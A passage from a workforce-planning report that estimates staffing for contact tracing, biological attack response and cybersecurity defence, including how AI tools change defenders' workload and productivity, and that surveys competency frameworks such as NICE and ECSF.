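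In May 2020 the calculator estimated that the country needed 184,000 workers. By early 2021 its estimate was 928,000, or 281 per 100,000 people, according to the Press Herald. Many people considered that unrealistic, and one of the university's own epidemiologists said that getting close to half that number would help greatly.

### How the calculation works

Calculators of this kind use some version of the following formula:

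tracers needed = cases per week × (hours per case + contacts per case × hours per contact) ÷ hours each tracer works per week

*Resource estimation for contact tracing, quarantine and monitoring activities for COVID-19 cases* (2020), from the European Union's disease control agency (ECDC), allows 15 staff hours per case for interviewing the patient, listing contacts, sorting them by risk and entering the data. It allows one more hour per contact for calling them and recording their answers. With 90 contacts per case, the total is 105 staff hours per case.

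ECDC also expected staff to check on 36 high-risk contacts per case every day for up to 14 days. At 20 minutes per contact per day, the checks add 168 hours, for a total of 273 hours per case.

Actual tracing could take far less time. *Coronavirus Disease Contact Tracing Outcomes and Cost, Salt Lake County, Utah, USA* reports that in spring 2020 staff spent 1,102 hours on 184 initial cases and their 1,499 contacts, or about 6 hours per case, with about 8 contacts each. The table applies both sets of times to an outbreak, with each tracer working 33 productive hours a week, as in the previous section.

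| Assumptions | Hours per case | Tracers for 100 cases a day | Tracers for 1,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDC, 90 contacts, daily checks | 273 | 5,790 | 57,900 |
| ECDC, 90 contacts, no daily checks | 105 | 2,230 | 22,300 |
| ECDC times, 10 contacts, no daily checks | 25 | 530 | 5,300 |
| Salt Lake County, 8 contacts | 6 | 130 | 1,270 |

The highest estimate is more than 40 times the lowest. ECDC published its figures on 2 March 2020, when European countries still hoped to contain the virus by following up every contact thoroughly. ECDC's time estimates suit the first few dozen cases of a dangerous disease, and Salt Lake County's are probably a better guide to a large epidemic. Automated text messages can replace most of the daily calls.

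Contacts per case also change during an epidemic. San Francisco's tracers expected the average to rise to 40 as businesses reopened, according to Route Fifty's *California Taps Libraries and Tax Offices To Recruit 20,000 New Disease Detectives* (2020). Reopening can therefore increase the workload even before cases rise. Local officials can change such inputs in the CDC's spreadsheet, *COVIDTracer 1.0*, but the CDC warns them not to treat the results as predictions.

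If the time spent on each case stays the same, the number of tracers needed rises in proportion to the number of cases. A benchmark such as 30 tracers per 100,000 people therefore makes sense only for a particular infection rate. Thirty tracers provide 990 hours a week, enough to handle about 24 new cases a day at 6 hours per case, but fewer than 6 a day at 25 hours per case.

A workforce of 928,000 would be about 281 tracers per 100,000 people. US health departments reported about 6.1 million cases in the month to 24 December 2020, or about 61 a day per 100,000 people. At that rate, the tracers would have had roughly 21 hours for each case, which is generous by Salt Lake County's standards but below ECDC's times for ten contacts.

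A government can staff contact tracing for the highest caseload at which it is fully effective, rather than for the worst week. A Johns Hopkins analysis cited in the Press Herald article found that US contact tracing could be fully effective only at or below 10 new cases a day per 100,000 people. Tracing every case at that rate would take about 13 tracers per 100,000 people at 6 hours per case, or 53 at 25 hours. For the United States, that is about 42,000 to 175,000 full-time equivalents, so the early proposal of 100,000 looks sensible.

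Above that rate, departments can trace the contacts most at risk first. ECDC advised starting with health workers and people who work with vulnerable groups, and said partial tracing would still slow the spread. Maryland shortened its questionnaire and prioritized the areas where the most tests were positive, which helped reduce its backlog sharply.

### What the tracers achieved

States hired contact tracers quickly at first, then slowed down. WHYY's *Coronavirus cases are surging. The contact tracing workforce is not* (2020) reports an NPR survey that found 37,110 tracers in mid-June 2020 and 41,960 at the end of July. Some states did not reply and others left out county staff, so the true totals were probably higher. NPR estimated that only four states and Washington, D.C. had enough tracers for their cases at the time, and that Texas, Florida and California each needed about 30,000.

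By early 2021 Johns Hopkins counted 70,500 contact tracing workers. *Case Investigation and Contact Tracing Efforts from Health Departments* (Stargel, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports CDC figures of 54,651 case investigators, who interview patients, and 54,905 contact tracers at health departments in December 2020. The combined CDC total is higher than the Johns Hopkins count, but it may count some people twice because in many places some staff did both jobs.

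If it doesn't, the country had about 110,000 people tracing contacts eight months after Watson and colleagues asked for 100,000 more. By then there were far too many cases for them. Even if all of them worked full time, they had about two and a half hours per case, less than half the time Salt Lake County had spent on each in the spring.

Contact tracing results were poor even before the winter of 2020–21. *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing in the US, 2020* (Lash, Moonan and colleagues, 2021) covered 14 places for four weeks each between June and October 2020. Staff interviewed 59% of the 74,185 people who tested positive, and only 33% of all those who tested positive named any contacts. Tracers notified 71% of the named contacts, an average of 0.7 people per case.

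Stargel and colleagues found lower rates across the country from November 2020 to December 2021. Health departments recorded 44.3 million cases, interviewed 41% of patients and notified 58% of the contacts they identified, or about 0.26 contacts per case. Only 6% of people who tested positive were already known to the departments as recent contacts, so tracing had missed most chains of infection.

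A lack of staff seems to explain only part of this. In the study by Lash and colleagues, places with many cases did worse. One rural department, using local people who often went door to door, interviewed all 40 of its patients and got contacts from every one. A suburban department with 8,987 cases interviewed a third of them and got contacts from 7%.

But many patients would not cooperate, and more staff could have only partly solved that. In the 14 places, 44% of interviewed patients named no contacts, though some may have had none or may have warned their contacts privately. In June 2021, when cases were at their lowest, each investigator had about 32 cases for the whole month, and departments still interviewed only about 62% of patients on average.

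This makes tracers less valuable than a simple calculation of hours suggests, and a planner who doubles their number should not expect to reach twice as many contacts. Staff whom people already know may do better than the same number of strangers in a call centre, although the rural department's tiny caseload also helped greatly.

Other countries recruited on a similar scale. *What do countries need to do* gives 18,000 call-centre tracers for the United Kingdom (about 27 per 100,000 people) and more than 5,000 for France (about 7 per 100,000). Germany aimed for up to 25 per 100,000, but only 24% of its local departments could meet the target.

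### People and FTEs in San Francisco

San Francisco went from having nobody working exclusively on COVID-19 contact tracing in early March 2020 to more than 150 trained staff by the end of June and more than 250 by September, according to *Mobilizing a COVID-19 Contact Tracing Workforce at Warp Speed* (Celentano, Sachdev and colleagues, 2021). Such headcounts can be misleading, because most of the first recruits were city employees, such as librarians, who could not do their normal jobs during the lockdown.

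San Francisco mobilised more than 270 people, who supplied 108 full-time equivalents (FTEs), or about 2.5 people for every full-time post. With about 900,000 residents, the city had 30 tracers per 100,000 people by headcount and 12 by FTEs. Whether it met NACCHO's benchmark or missed it by more than half therefore depends on the unit used. At the same ratio of people to posts, a national need for 100,000 FTEs would have meant training about 250,000 people.

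The programme worked well in its first months. Reid, Enanoria and colleagues (2021) report in *The SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* that between mid-April and early June, staff reached 85% of the 1,633 patients outside known outbreak settings such as nursing homes, and notified 84% of the contacts they traced. The wait before staff first tried to call a contact fell from about five days to less than one.

Conditions were favourable, though, because the city had about 3 of these cases a day per 100,000 people and residents under lockdown met few others. Although tracers reached so many patients, they notified only about 0.6 contacts per case, about the same as in the 14 places that Lash and colleagues studied. San Francisco's figure was low partly because there were fewer contacts to find.

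The lockdown also made staff available by closing libraries and offices. Once these reopened, their employees would have to return to their usual jobs just as each patient began to have more contacts. In an outbreak without a lockdown, a city could not count on borrowing so many people and would have to hire them or take them from other public services.

### Other biological events

Responding to an attack with a contagious respiratory virus would probably require a surge of public health workers much like the one for COVID-19. The main difference might be at the start, because someone who released a virus in several cities could cause hundreds of infections before anyone noticed. ECDC cites modelling in which containment becomes less likely as the number of initial cases grows. States could not easily lend each other contact tracers if they all needed them in the same week.

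Smallpox would need fewer tracers per infection than COVID-19 did at its peak, but more staff of other kinds. It spreads mainly after symptoms begin, and vaccination soon after exposure can prevent the disease, so tracers have a better chance of stopping each chain of transmission. *Health system capacity in Sydney, Australia*, which modelled a deliberate release, assumed 11 contacts per case and 10 contacts traced per worker per day. At those rates, tracing 90% of the contacts of 100 new cases a day would take about 100 tracers.

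That rate may be optimistic. During COVID-19, each staff member in King County, Washington, managed about one interview and three notifications a day, according to *Modeling the effect of exposure notification and non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*. The Sydney model also assumed that at least half of contacts would need supervised quarantine in individual rooms. With 100 cases a day, about 500 more people would enter quarantine every day, and vaccinated staff would have to look after them.

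Anthrax and botulinum toxin do not normally spread from person to person, so contact tracers would have little to do. Investigators would need to find out where and when the release happened and who was there. After an anthrax attack, other staff would have to hand out antibiotics quickly, possibly to a whole city. The COVID-19 tracing figures cannot be used to estimate how many staff that would take.

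Even a threat that never reaches a country can take up its public health workers' time. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, US health departments monitored nearly 30,000 travellers from West Africa. They found no cases, but Watson and colleagues write that the work stretched many departments to capacity.

### Laboratories and hospitals

There is much less evidence on how many laboratory and hospital workers an attack would require. In San Francisco, COVID-19 tests rose from 453 to 3,295 a day in eight weeks, but Reid and colleagues do not say how many more laboratory staff this took. Machines and supplies can limit testing as much as people do, so laboratory staffing may not need to grow in proportion to the number of samples.

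Collecting samples can take a lot of labour. ECDC allowed 3.5 hours of a health worker's time and 3 hours of a driver's to test one contact at home. Those 6.5 hours are more than Salt Lake County spent on an average case and all its contacts. Asking people to come to a testing site saves most of that time, but may be unsafe if the disease is very dangerous.

A planner can estimate how many nurses hospitals need with the previous section's method for posts staffed day and night. Suppose an attack puts 1,000 people in intensive care at once and each nurse can look after two of them. The hospitals need 500 nurses on duty at all times, which at 5.1 FTEs per post is 2,550 FTEs. If each patient needs their own nurse, the number doubles. Very few library or tax office staff could do this work, although they could trace contacts, so a country would have to rely largely on the nurses it already had.

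## How AI changes the work each defender faces and can do

AI changes a staffing estimate in two ways. It can increase the amount of defensive work, and it can increase how much of that work each person finishes. One line covers both:

staff needed = staff needed without AI × growth in work ÷ AI productivity multiplier

The AI productivity multiplier is the amount of work a defender finishes with AI tools divided by the amount they finish without them. If the work doubles and the multiplier is 1.6, a team of 100 has to grow to 125. In cybersecurity, the work grew quickly in 2026. The measured multipliers there are modest, and most come from companies that sell the tools. In public health, AI helps most with data and least with jobs that need somebody on site.

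### More attacks

In November 2026 Britain's NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which a planner can't put straight into the formula because it isn't a number. Martin attributes the rise to attackers adopting "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally built for security testers that lets an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Combined with cheap open models, the frameworks search a network exhaustively and cost little to run. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. A monitoring team should therefore expect more alerts, many of them fairly obvious.

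On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both can be true, since attackers who switch to AI tools may partly be using them for attacks they would have made anyway. The security company Sophos points out in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that AI often leaves no trace in the records investigators examine, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than anyone can prove.

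The increase may fall mainly on organisations that attackers used to ignore. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that poorly defended companies were safe largely because most steps of an attack needed a trained person, and there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them. Suppose breaking into a small clinic takes $10,000 of a skilled attacker's time and brings in $4,000 on average. Few criminals would bother. If AI reduces the cost to $1,000, the clinic becomes worth attacking, and so do thousands of others like it.

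Such organisations are common. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. They published their argument as a prediction in August 2025, and the NCSC's account of familiar weaknesses being exploited at greater scale fits it well.

If a planner applies the formula by doubling current staff, a clinic with no security staff will still have none. The growth factor has to apply to the work that needs doing, including work nobody does now, or the estimate will miss the organisations whose risk has grown most.

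### More flaws to fix

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and gave about 50 partners access to it under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

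Public counts have risen sharply too. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports 97,664 new entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, had predicted 66,000 for the year, a total the catalogue passed in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

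Project Glasswing directly accounts for little of the increase. The security firm VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 of the year's entries, about 0.5%, though partners may have reported others under their own names. A VulnCheck researcher thought AI-assisted searching caused most of the growth, which would mean many other people are doing it with other tools. Restricting one model would probably not bring the number of entries back down.

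As the number of software flaws grows, the work of the companies that write the software probably grows almost in proportion. The work of a hospital that installs the updates grows more slowly, because it uses only a small part of the world's software and software makers bundle their fixes. For example, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in July (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*) and delivered the fixes in a single monthly release.

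Attackers also use only a small share of the flaws, about 1.4% by VulnCheck's count. That share is roughly the same as before, but the total has doubled, so the number of flaws exploited has roughly doubled too. Narrower counts show smaller increases. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, which makes the monthly rate about 67% higher. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a list of flaws known to have been exploited, and KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 in 2025.

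A growth factor of about 1.5 to 2 seems reasonable for a team that has time to fix only the most dangerous flaws. The team would still have to read the rest to decide which it could leave.

### Why fixing takes longer than finding

After AI finds a software flaw, someone still has to reproduce it to make sure it is real, judge how serious it is and check that nobody has already fixed it. The software's maintainers then write and test a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it.

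Anthropic's work on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, shows how far checking and fixing flaws can lag behind finding them. By late May 2026, its model Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws in more than 1,000 projects as high or critical. Human experts had assessed 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

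The figure of 75 makes matters look worse than they were, because many of the reports were only weeks old and maintainers normally have 90 days. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports from other people. Anthropic has since begun to move its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and deploying the fixes, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

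If an expert needed one day to check each of the roughly 4,450 flagged flaws that nobody had yet assessed, the checking alone would take about 21 FTEs a year. The one-day figure is a guess, but a planner could replace it with a real average after a few weeks of triage.

Installing fixes can take far more people. In the second quarter of 2026, Bank of America added about 1,000 contractors to some 3,000 technical staff who were already working on flaws that AI had found (Faridi, 2026, *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*). The bank's chief executive expects not to need the contractors in the long run (CBINEWS, 2026, *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工*). Few hospitals or water utilities could hire on anything like that scale.

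Teams can't install every update at once, because a faulty one can stop a system as effectively as an attack. Hendrix and Faler list outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and elsewhere within about a week in November, which suggested that hurried patching was causing damage.

Waiting to patch is also dangerous, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Google's researchers think hackers are using AI to work backwards from fixes to attacks. Sophos describes a flaw in Ivanti Sentry that attackers exploited within 24 hours of somebody publishing demonstration code. By December the NCSC was urging organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

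A deadline of hours requires more staff even if the total work stays the same. In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 essential operators had half an FTE for patching and maintenance. That person is at work for about 17 of the week's 168 hours, so an urgent fix would usually arrive when nobody was there to test it. The operator would need people on call or a shared team that could act for it.

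### How much more one person can do

The productivity multiplier depends on how much of a job AI speeds up, as well as how fast it makes that part. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the total gain is:

multiplier = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a task list takes 100 hours and AI does 60 hours' worth of it five times as fast, so p = 0.6 and s = 5. Those 60 hours shrink to 12 and the other 40 don't change, so the list now takes 52 hours. The multiplier is 100 ÷ 52, or about 1.9. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

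| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |

Better AI raises a defender's output only modestly if it speeds up a small part of the job. If that part takes 30% of working time, even completing it instantly raises output by only 43%. For output to multiply many times over, AI must take over nearly all of the job, including the testing and approval that people now do.

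Checking the AI's work reduces the gain further. If a defender in the 100-hour example spends 10 hours reviewing its output, the list takes 62 hours and the multiplier falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

Microsoft's economists ran randomised trials of its Security Copilot assistant, beginning with *Randomized Controlled Trial for Microsoft Security Copilot* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2023). Participants summarised an incident, analysed a suspicious script, wrote a report and chose a response. In the trial with experienced analysts, those with the assistant were 22% faster and 7% more accurate. Novices with the assistant were 26% faster, and their accuracy improved much more than that of experienced analysts.

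A later study, *Beyond the Hype* (2025), found larger gains. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had 148 analysts investigate two realistic alerts with or without an AI agent. The assisted analysts were 45 to 61% faster and 22 to 29% more accurate. Dropzone AI, which sells the agent, commissioned the study, and Microsoft was testing its own product in the earlier study, so both companies had reason to choose tasks that suited their tools.

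If "45 to 61% faster" means that the work took 45 to 61% less time, the speedup s is between 1.8 and 2.6. If investigating alerts takes half of an analyst's week, the multiplier for the whole job is only 1.3 to 1.4. Current models are much more capable than those in either study, so s has probably risen since, but the half of the week that the studies did not test may have changed much less.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at a security operations centre asked an AI model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help reading technical data and wording their reports. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4% of the questions.

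In software development, a large gain in one task can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Under the formula, those figures would fit if writing code were a little over a third of the work of a release. Other explanations are possible, and the study covered programmers rather than security staff. But a security fix is also software that somebody has to test and release, so a planner who measured only how fast AI drafts fixes would probably overestimate the gain in finished fixes.

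Bank of America's chief executive said its technical engineering teams had become about 10% more efficient, according to CBINEWS. For 3,000 people, that would equal about 300 extra staff, less than a third of the contractors the bank brought in. The 10% covers engineering in general and may not apply to fixing flaws.

### Whether AI will replace defenders

Some people expect AI to do most of the defending, and it already does a good deal. Mozilla's chief technology officer said in April that his team had found no kind of flaw that people could discover but Mythos Preview could not. AI can also help write fixes. In three weeks, companies used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, where they didn't have to wait for volunteers. This suggests that some of the delay in patching open-source software comes from how the work is organised, and that companies that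 control their code can move much faster.

The surge of flaws may also subside. Murphy and Stone cite Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), who argued that any fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who invests enough can find nearly all of them. If developers scan new code before they release it, fewer flaws will reach users. The present rush would then be a one-off effort to clear old mistakes, and a country that trained thousands of people to install patches might not need them by the time they qualified.

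Speed is another reason to automate, because no human team can respond within seconds, around the clock, on thousands of networks. According to Computer Weekly, Britain is planning a national system called Cyber Shield, in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend against attacks, without necessarily needing human intervention.

The argument that people are the limiting factor comes from the same agency. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attack and defence differ in ways that better models don't remove. An attacker's AI can check whether an attack worked and easily try again if it didn't. A defender's AI has no such clear signal, and it acts on live systems that people depend on. For example, a firewall rule that blocks an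 intruder may also block the payroll system. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh and take responsibility for each action, and that automated defence is not yet ready to be relied on.

History gives this view some support. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, easy-to-use hacking tools caused similar alarm in the 2000s. Attackers and defenders both adopted them, and human skill still mattered. The comparison is limited because today's models can plan an attack or write a fix, which those tools could not do.

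Each side is probably right about different tasks. The NCSC suggests judging whether to automate an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Cutting one suspicious laptop off the network affects one person and takes a minute to undo, so an AI agent could reasonably do it alone. Changing a waterworks' control system could affect a city, so an engineer should approve it. As confidence in the agents grows, they will be allowed to take more actions alone, which raises p in the formula.

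Chismon's point about accountability may also weaken. People already let software block spam and stop suspicious card payments without approving each decision, because they have long experience of how often it makes mistakes. Defensive agents could earn the same trust, but people would need years of experience with them first.

Even very capable agents would not reduce staff in proportion to the work they took over. In the earlier example, 50 shared security operations centres with four seats each needed about 1,020 FTEs to watch 1,000 operators. If AI handled 90% of the alerts, the remaining work would fill only a few hours a day at each centre. But keeping one person on duty at each centre at all times would still take about 255 FTEs, a fall of 75%. Getting below that would mean merging centres or leaving some unstaffed at night.

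The 500 FTEs who patch and maintain the operators' own systems are a harder case. If their work grew by half, the operators would need about 580 FTEs with a multiplier of 1.3, or about 210 with a multiplier of 3.6. The evidence so far is much closer to 1.3. A planner could use a multiplier of 1.3 to 1.5 for the next year or two and measure it again every few months. Cutting training places in the expectation of 3.6 would be risky, because a country could not quickly replace the people it had not trained if the agents performed worse than expected. AI may already be reducing the number of junior jobs, but that is weak evidence of how many experienced people a country needs.

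### Public health work

For biological threats, a planner chooses the size of outbreak to prepare for, so the growth in work is an assumption rather than a measurement. How much the work grows varies greatly between tasks.

Disease surveillance is mostly data work, which suits AI well. The Associated Press reported in 2020 that HealthMap, an automated system in Boston, sent one of the first international alerts about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, but rated their seriousness only three out of five. ProMED, a network run by human experts, published a more detailed warning about half an hour later. Today's models would probably judge such reports better, though a health department would still need an epidemiologist to decide whether an alert justified an investigation.

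AI can also speed up the search for the source of an outbreak. Legionnaires' disease often spreads from the cooling towers of large buildings, and investigators used to look for the towers by eye in aerial photographs. *Automated cooling tower detection through deep learning for Legionnaires' disease outbreak investigations* (Wong, Segura and colleagues, 2024) describes software that searched more than 600 times as fast as people did. Somebody must still go to each tower and take a water sample, so the whole investigation speeds up far less. The same would be true of finding where an attacker had released anthrax.

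In case investigation, AI can find phone numbers, translate, take notes and fill in forms. At Salt Lake County's six hours per case, 1,000 cases a day would require about 1,270 contact tracers. If the tasks AI can help with take 40% of the time and AI does them four times as fast, each tracer could handle about 1.4 times as many cases, and the number of tracers needed would fall to about 890. If cases were doubling every week, their growth would cancel this saving in about four days.

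AI might also conduct some of the interviews, which would raise the multiplier considerably. But many patients did not answer the phone or name their contacts even when a person called. Some might tell a machine more than they would tell an official, and others would hang up. A health department could test this cheaply by randomly assigning patients to an AI or a human interviewer during an ordinary outbreak of food poisoning.

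In laboratory work too, AI can do some tasks, such as interpreting results and helping when a test fails. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening for people aged 15 or over. Staff still have to take the X-ray, collect the sputum and handle dangerous samples safely. For a test at home, AI could plan the route, but a health worker and a driver would still have to make the trip.

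Nursing perhaps has the lowest multiplier. AI can shorten the paperwork, but a patient on a ventilator needs a nurse close by for the whole shift. Planners should therefore leave the earlier estimate of 2,550 FTEs for 1,000 intensive care patients almost unchanged, and apply the larger multipliers only to staff who work mainly with data.

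## Turning a headcount into roles and skills

A planner who knows that a country needs 500 more defenders still has to decide whom to recruit and what to teach them. A competency framework, which is a published list of the tasks in a field and the knowledge and skills they require, helps with both. The planner picks out the tasks the 500 people would do, looks up what they would need to know, and looks for people who already know some of it. Cybersecurity frameworks describe tasks in detail but have been slow to define how well someone has to do them. Public health frameworks tend to define levels of skill better than they describe tasks.

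### The US framework for cybersecurity

The best-known framework comes from NICE, the federal education programme that helps run CyberSeek. NICE belongs to NIST, the US standards agency. Federal agencies use the framework to identify their cybersecurity staff, and other employers can use it too.

*Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity (NICE Framework)* (Petersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) is built from three kinds of short statement. A task statement describes a piece of work, such as determining the cause of a network alert. A knowledge statement describes something a person has to know, such as the stages of a cyberattack, and a skill statement describes something they have to be able to do, such as analysing log files.

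A work role groups the tasks for which someone is responsible, and one job may cover several roles. According to Infosec Institute's *What is the NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity?*, from a company that sells security training, the current version has 42 work roles in five categories:

| Category | Work roles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and governance | 17 | Cybersecurity policy and planning |
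| Design and development | 9 | Secure software development |
| Implementation and operation | 7 | Systems administration |
| Protection and defence | 7 | Incident response |
| Investigation | 2 | Digital evidence analysis |

A planner who counted only the protection and defence category would miss many of the people who install patches, because systems administrators are in a different category. Comparisons over time also need care because, according to NIST's *Change Logs*, NIST removed the cyberspace effects and cyberspace intelligence categories in March 2025, and their roles are now in the Defense Department's framework.

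The framework also has competency areas, each covering knowledge and skills in one subject, such as cryptography. NIST (2025) lists 11 of them. They suit people who need to understand a subject without taking on a whole security role, such as a lawyer who advises on AI contracts.

Many roles share statements, so a planner can use the framework to find people to retrain. *NICE Framework v2.2.0*, a reference guide compiled from NIST's data, counts 106 statements for incident response. Of these, 61 also belong to defensive cybersecurity, the role that analyses data from security tools, and 48 to digital forensics. An analyst who does defensive cybersecurity would have 45 statements left to learn.

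Retraining between two roles can be much harder in one direction than the other. An incident responder moving into digital forensics would have to learn 133 of its 181 statements, while a forensics specialist moving into incident response would have to learn only 58. These counts are only a rough guide, since one statement can cover an afternoon's reading and another a specialism that takes years to master.

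### What the 2025 and 2026 versions added

NIST named AI security as a competency area in March 2024, but gave it only a title and a description. NIST proposed a list of statements for the area in June 2025, according to its *NICE Framework Latest Updates*, and published the final list that December, 21 months after naming the area.

The AI security competency area in NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) has 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. NIST wrote 38 of the 90 for this release and reused existing statements for the rest. The statements describe someone who understands AI systems and can use them securely. Like other competency areas, AI security contains no tasks, so it can help a college design a course but does not define a job.

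NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (April 2026) added a work role for managing security risks in the supply of technology products, and statements on cryptography and on building security into software development. The framework now has 2,211 statements, of which 962 cover tasks, 693 knowledge and 556 skills. NIST (2026) had also proposed roles for risk management and for running training programmes, but this version includes neither.

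NIST also deleted some statements for being too broad, including "Skill in allocating resources". This was sensible, because such a vague skill would be hard to test, and nearly every manager would claim to have it.

The work roles have been slower to include AI. In June 2025, NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* set out a plan to add AI tasks, knowledge and skills to existing and new roles. In version 2.2.0, none of the 106 statements for incident response mentions AI.

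AI has already changed cyber work. NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), a webinar held in July, included an ISC2 survey about the previous year. Of the respondents, 65% were spending more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% more time checking AI output. A planner using the incident response role should add tasks such as checking an AI agent's conclusion before cutting a machine off the network.

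Courses based on a framework can fall further behind. Educators at the webinar had written college programmes on AI and cybersecurity in six months and found that AI was changing faster than they could develop the material. Colleges in that scheme only have to show every five years that their courses still meet its requirements.

### The European framework

The *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework* (2022), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is much simpler, with 12 role profiles. Its incident responder profile lists 11 tasks, 6 skills and 13 areas of knowledge, a total of 30 items compared with 106 in the US role. The skills include working under pressure, which the US list leaves out. The profile also covers analysts in security operations centres, most of whom would come under defensive cybersecurity in the US framework. The same workforce could therefore have far more "incident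 responders" under the European framework than under the US one.

Perrone, d'Ambrosio and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a unified European Cybersecurity Skills Framework*, asked experts to compare the European framework with seven others, and they identified six structural limitations. Unlike the US framework, it has no codes for individual statements and no explicit links between tasks and skills, so a planner has to judge which of the six skills each task needs. Its simplicity does make it easier for non-specialists to use. Bortolaso (2025), in *Cybersecurity roles and skills for NIS2 Essential and Important Entities*, describes how ENISA has matched the framework's profiles to the duties in NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law. A hospital can therefore start from what the law requires and work out which roles to fill. According to ENISA's *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF)*,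 a revision under way will add proficiency levels, and a public consultation is planned for the end of 2026.

### Frameworks for public health

In the United States, the most general list of public health skills is the Core Competencies for Public Health Professionals, which a council of public health and academic organisations revised in 2021. It covers eight areas, including data analysis, communication and management, at three levels: front-line and support staff, supervisors and programme managers, and executives.

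The Applied Epidemiology Competencies, first published by the CDC and the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists in 2006, have separate lists for entry-level staff, mid-level staff, senior managers and senior scientists. For example, an entry-level epidemiologist might help with an investigation that a senior one designs.

In 2011, the CDC and the Association of Public Health Laboratories published biosafety guidelines for entry-level, mid-level and senior staff who handle dangerous organisms. The guidelines cover recognising hazards, controlling them and responding to accidents. A 2010 preparedness and response model covers emergencies more generally and was written mainly for mid-level staff.

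None of these sets defines a work role for contact tracers, although US health departments needed tens of thousands of them in 2020. A department could find general competencies in communication and data handling in them, but it would have to write its own list of tasks.

Dividing competencies by seniority can also mislead. NIST's *Measuring Cybersecurity Workforce Capabilities*, a 2022 report to Congress, warns against treating career level as a measure of ability, because a newcomer may know a recent technology better than someone with ten years in the field. The same is probably true in public health, where a department's best interviewer may well be a front-line investigator who has never wanted to manage anyone.

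### An incident responder's tasks

CISA lists 29 tasks for the US incident response role. A beginner can do part of most of these tasks, but an expert has to do the rest. The Interagency Federal Cyber Career Pathways Working Group's *Career Pathway Cyber Defense Incident Responder (531)* (2020) divides the core tasks into entry, intermediate and advanced work. The table simplifies four of these tasks. The training times in its headings are rough judgements and do not come from the working group.

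| Task | Teachable in days | Needs months of supervised practice | Needs years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse alerts | Look up whether a file or address is known to be malicious | Rule out false alarms and compare other records | Check colleagues' reasoning and decide whether to act |
| Collect evidence | Copy a disk using a checklist | Search the copy and work out what happened when | Examine hidden or encrypted data from an unfamiliar attack |
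| Coordinate the response | Compile analysts' notes | Check the notes and run a routine response | Assign roles in a complex incident |
| Review the incident | Help draft the report | Write the report | Lead the review and approve other people's reports |

The "days" column assumes that the recruit already understands networks and operating systems. An IT support technician could start on this work within a week or two, but a librarian would first have to learn how computers communicate. A country that needs extra responders quickly will therefore have to recruit mostly people who already work in IT.

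Federal staffing data suggest that few people begin their careers as incident responders. The working group found that 78% of federal incident responders were in grades 12 to 14 of a 15-grade pay scale, and only 14% were in grades 9 or 11. The group lists defence analyst and infrastructure support specialist as typical previous roles. A government that wants more responders in three years may need to hire more people into those roles now.

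### A disease investigator's tasks

The same method works for a disease investigator, though here both the tasks and the times are judgements.

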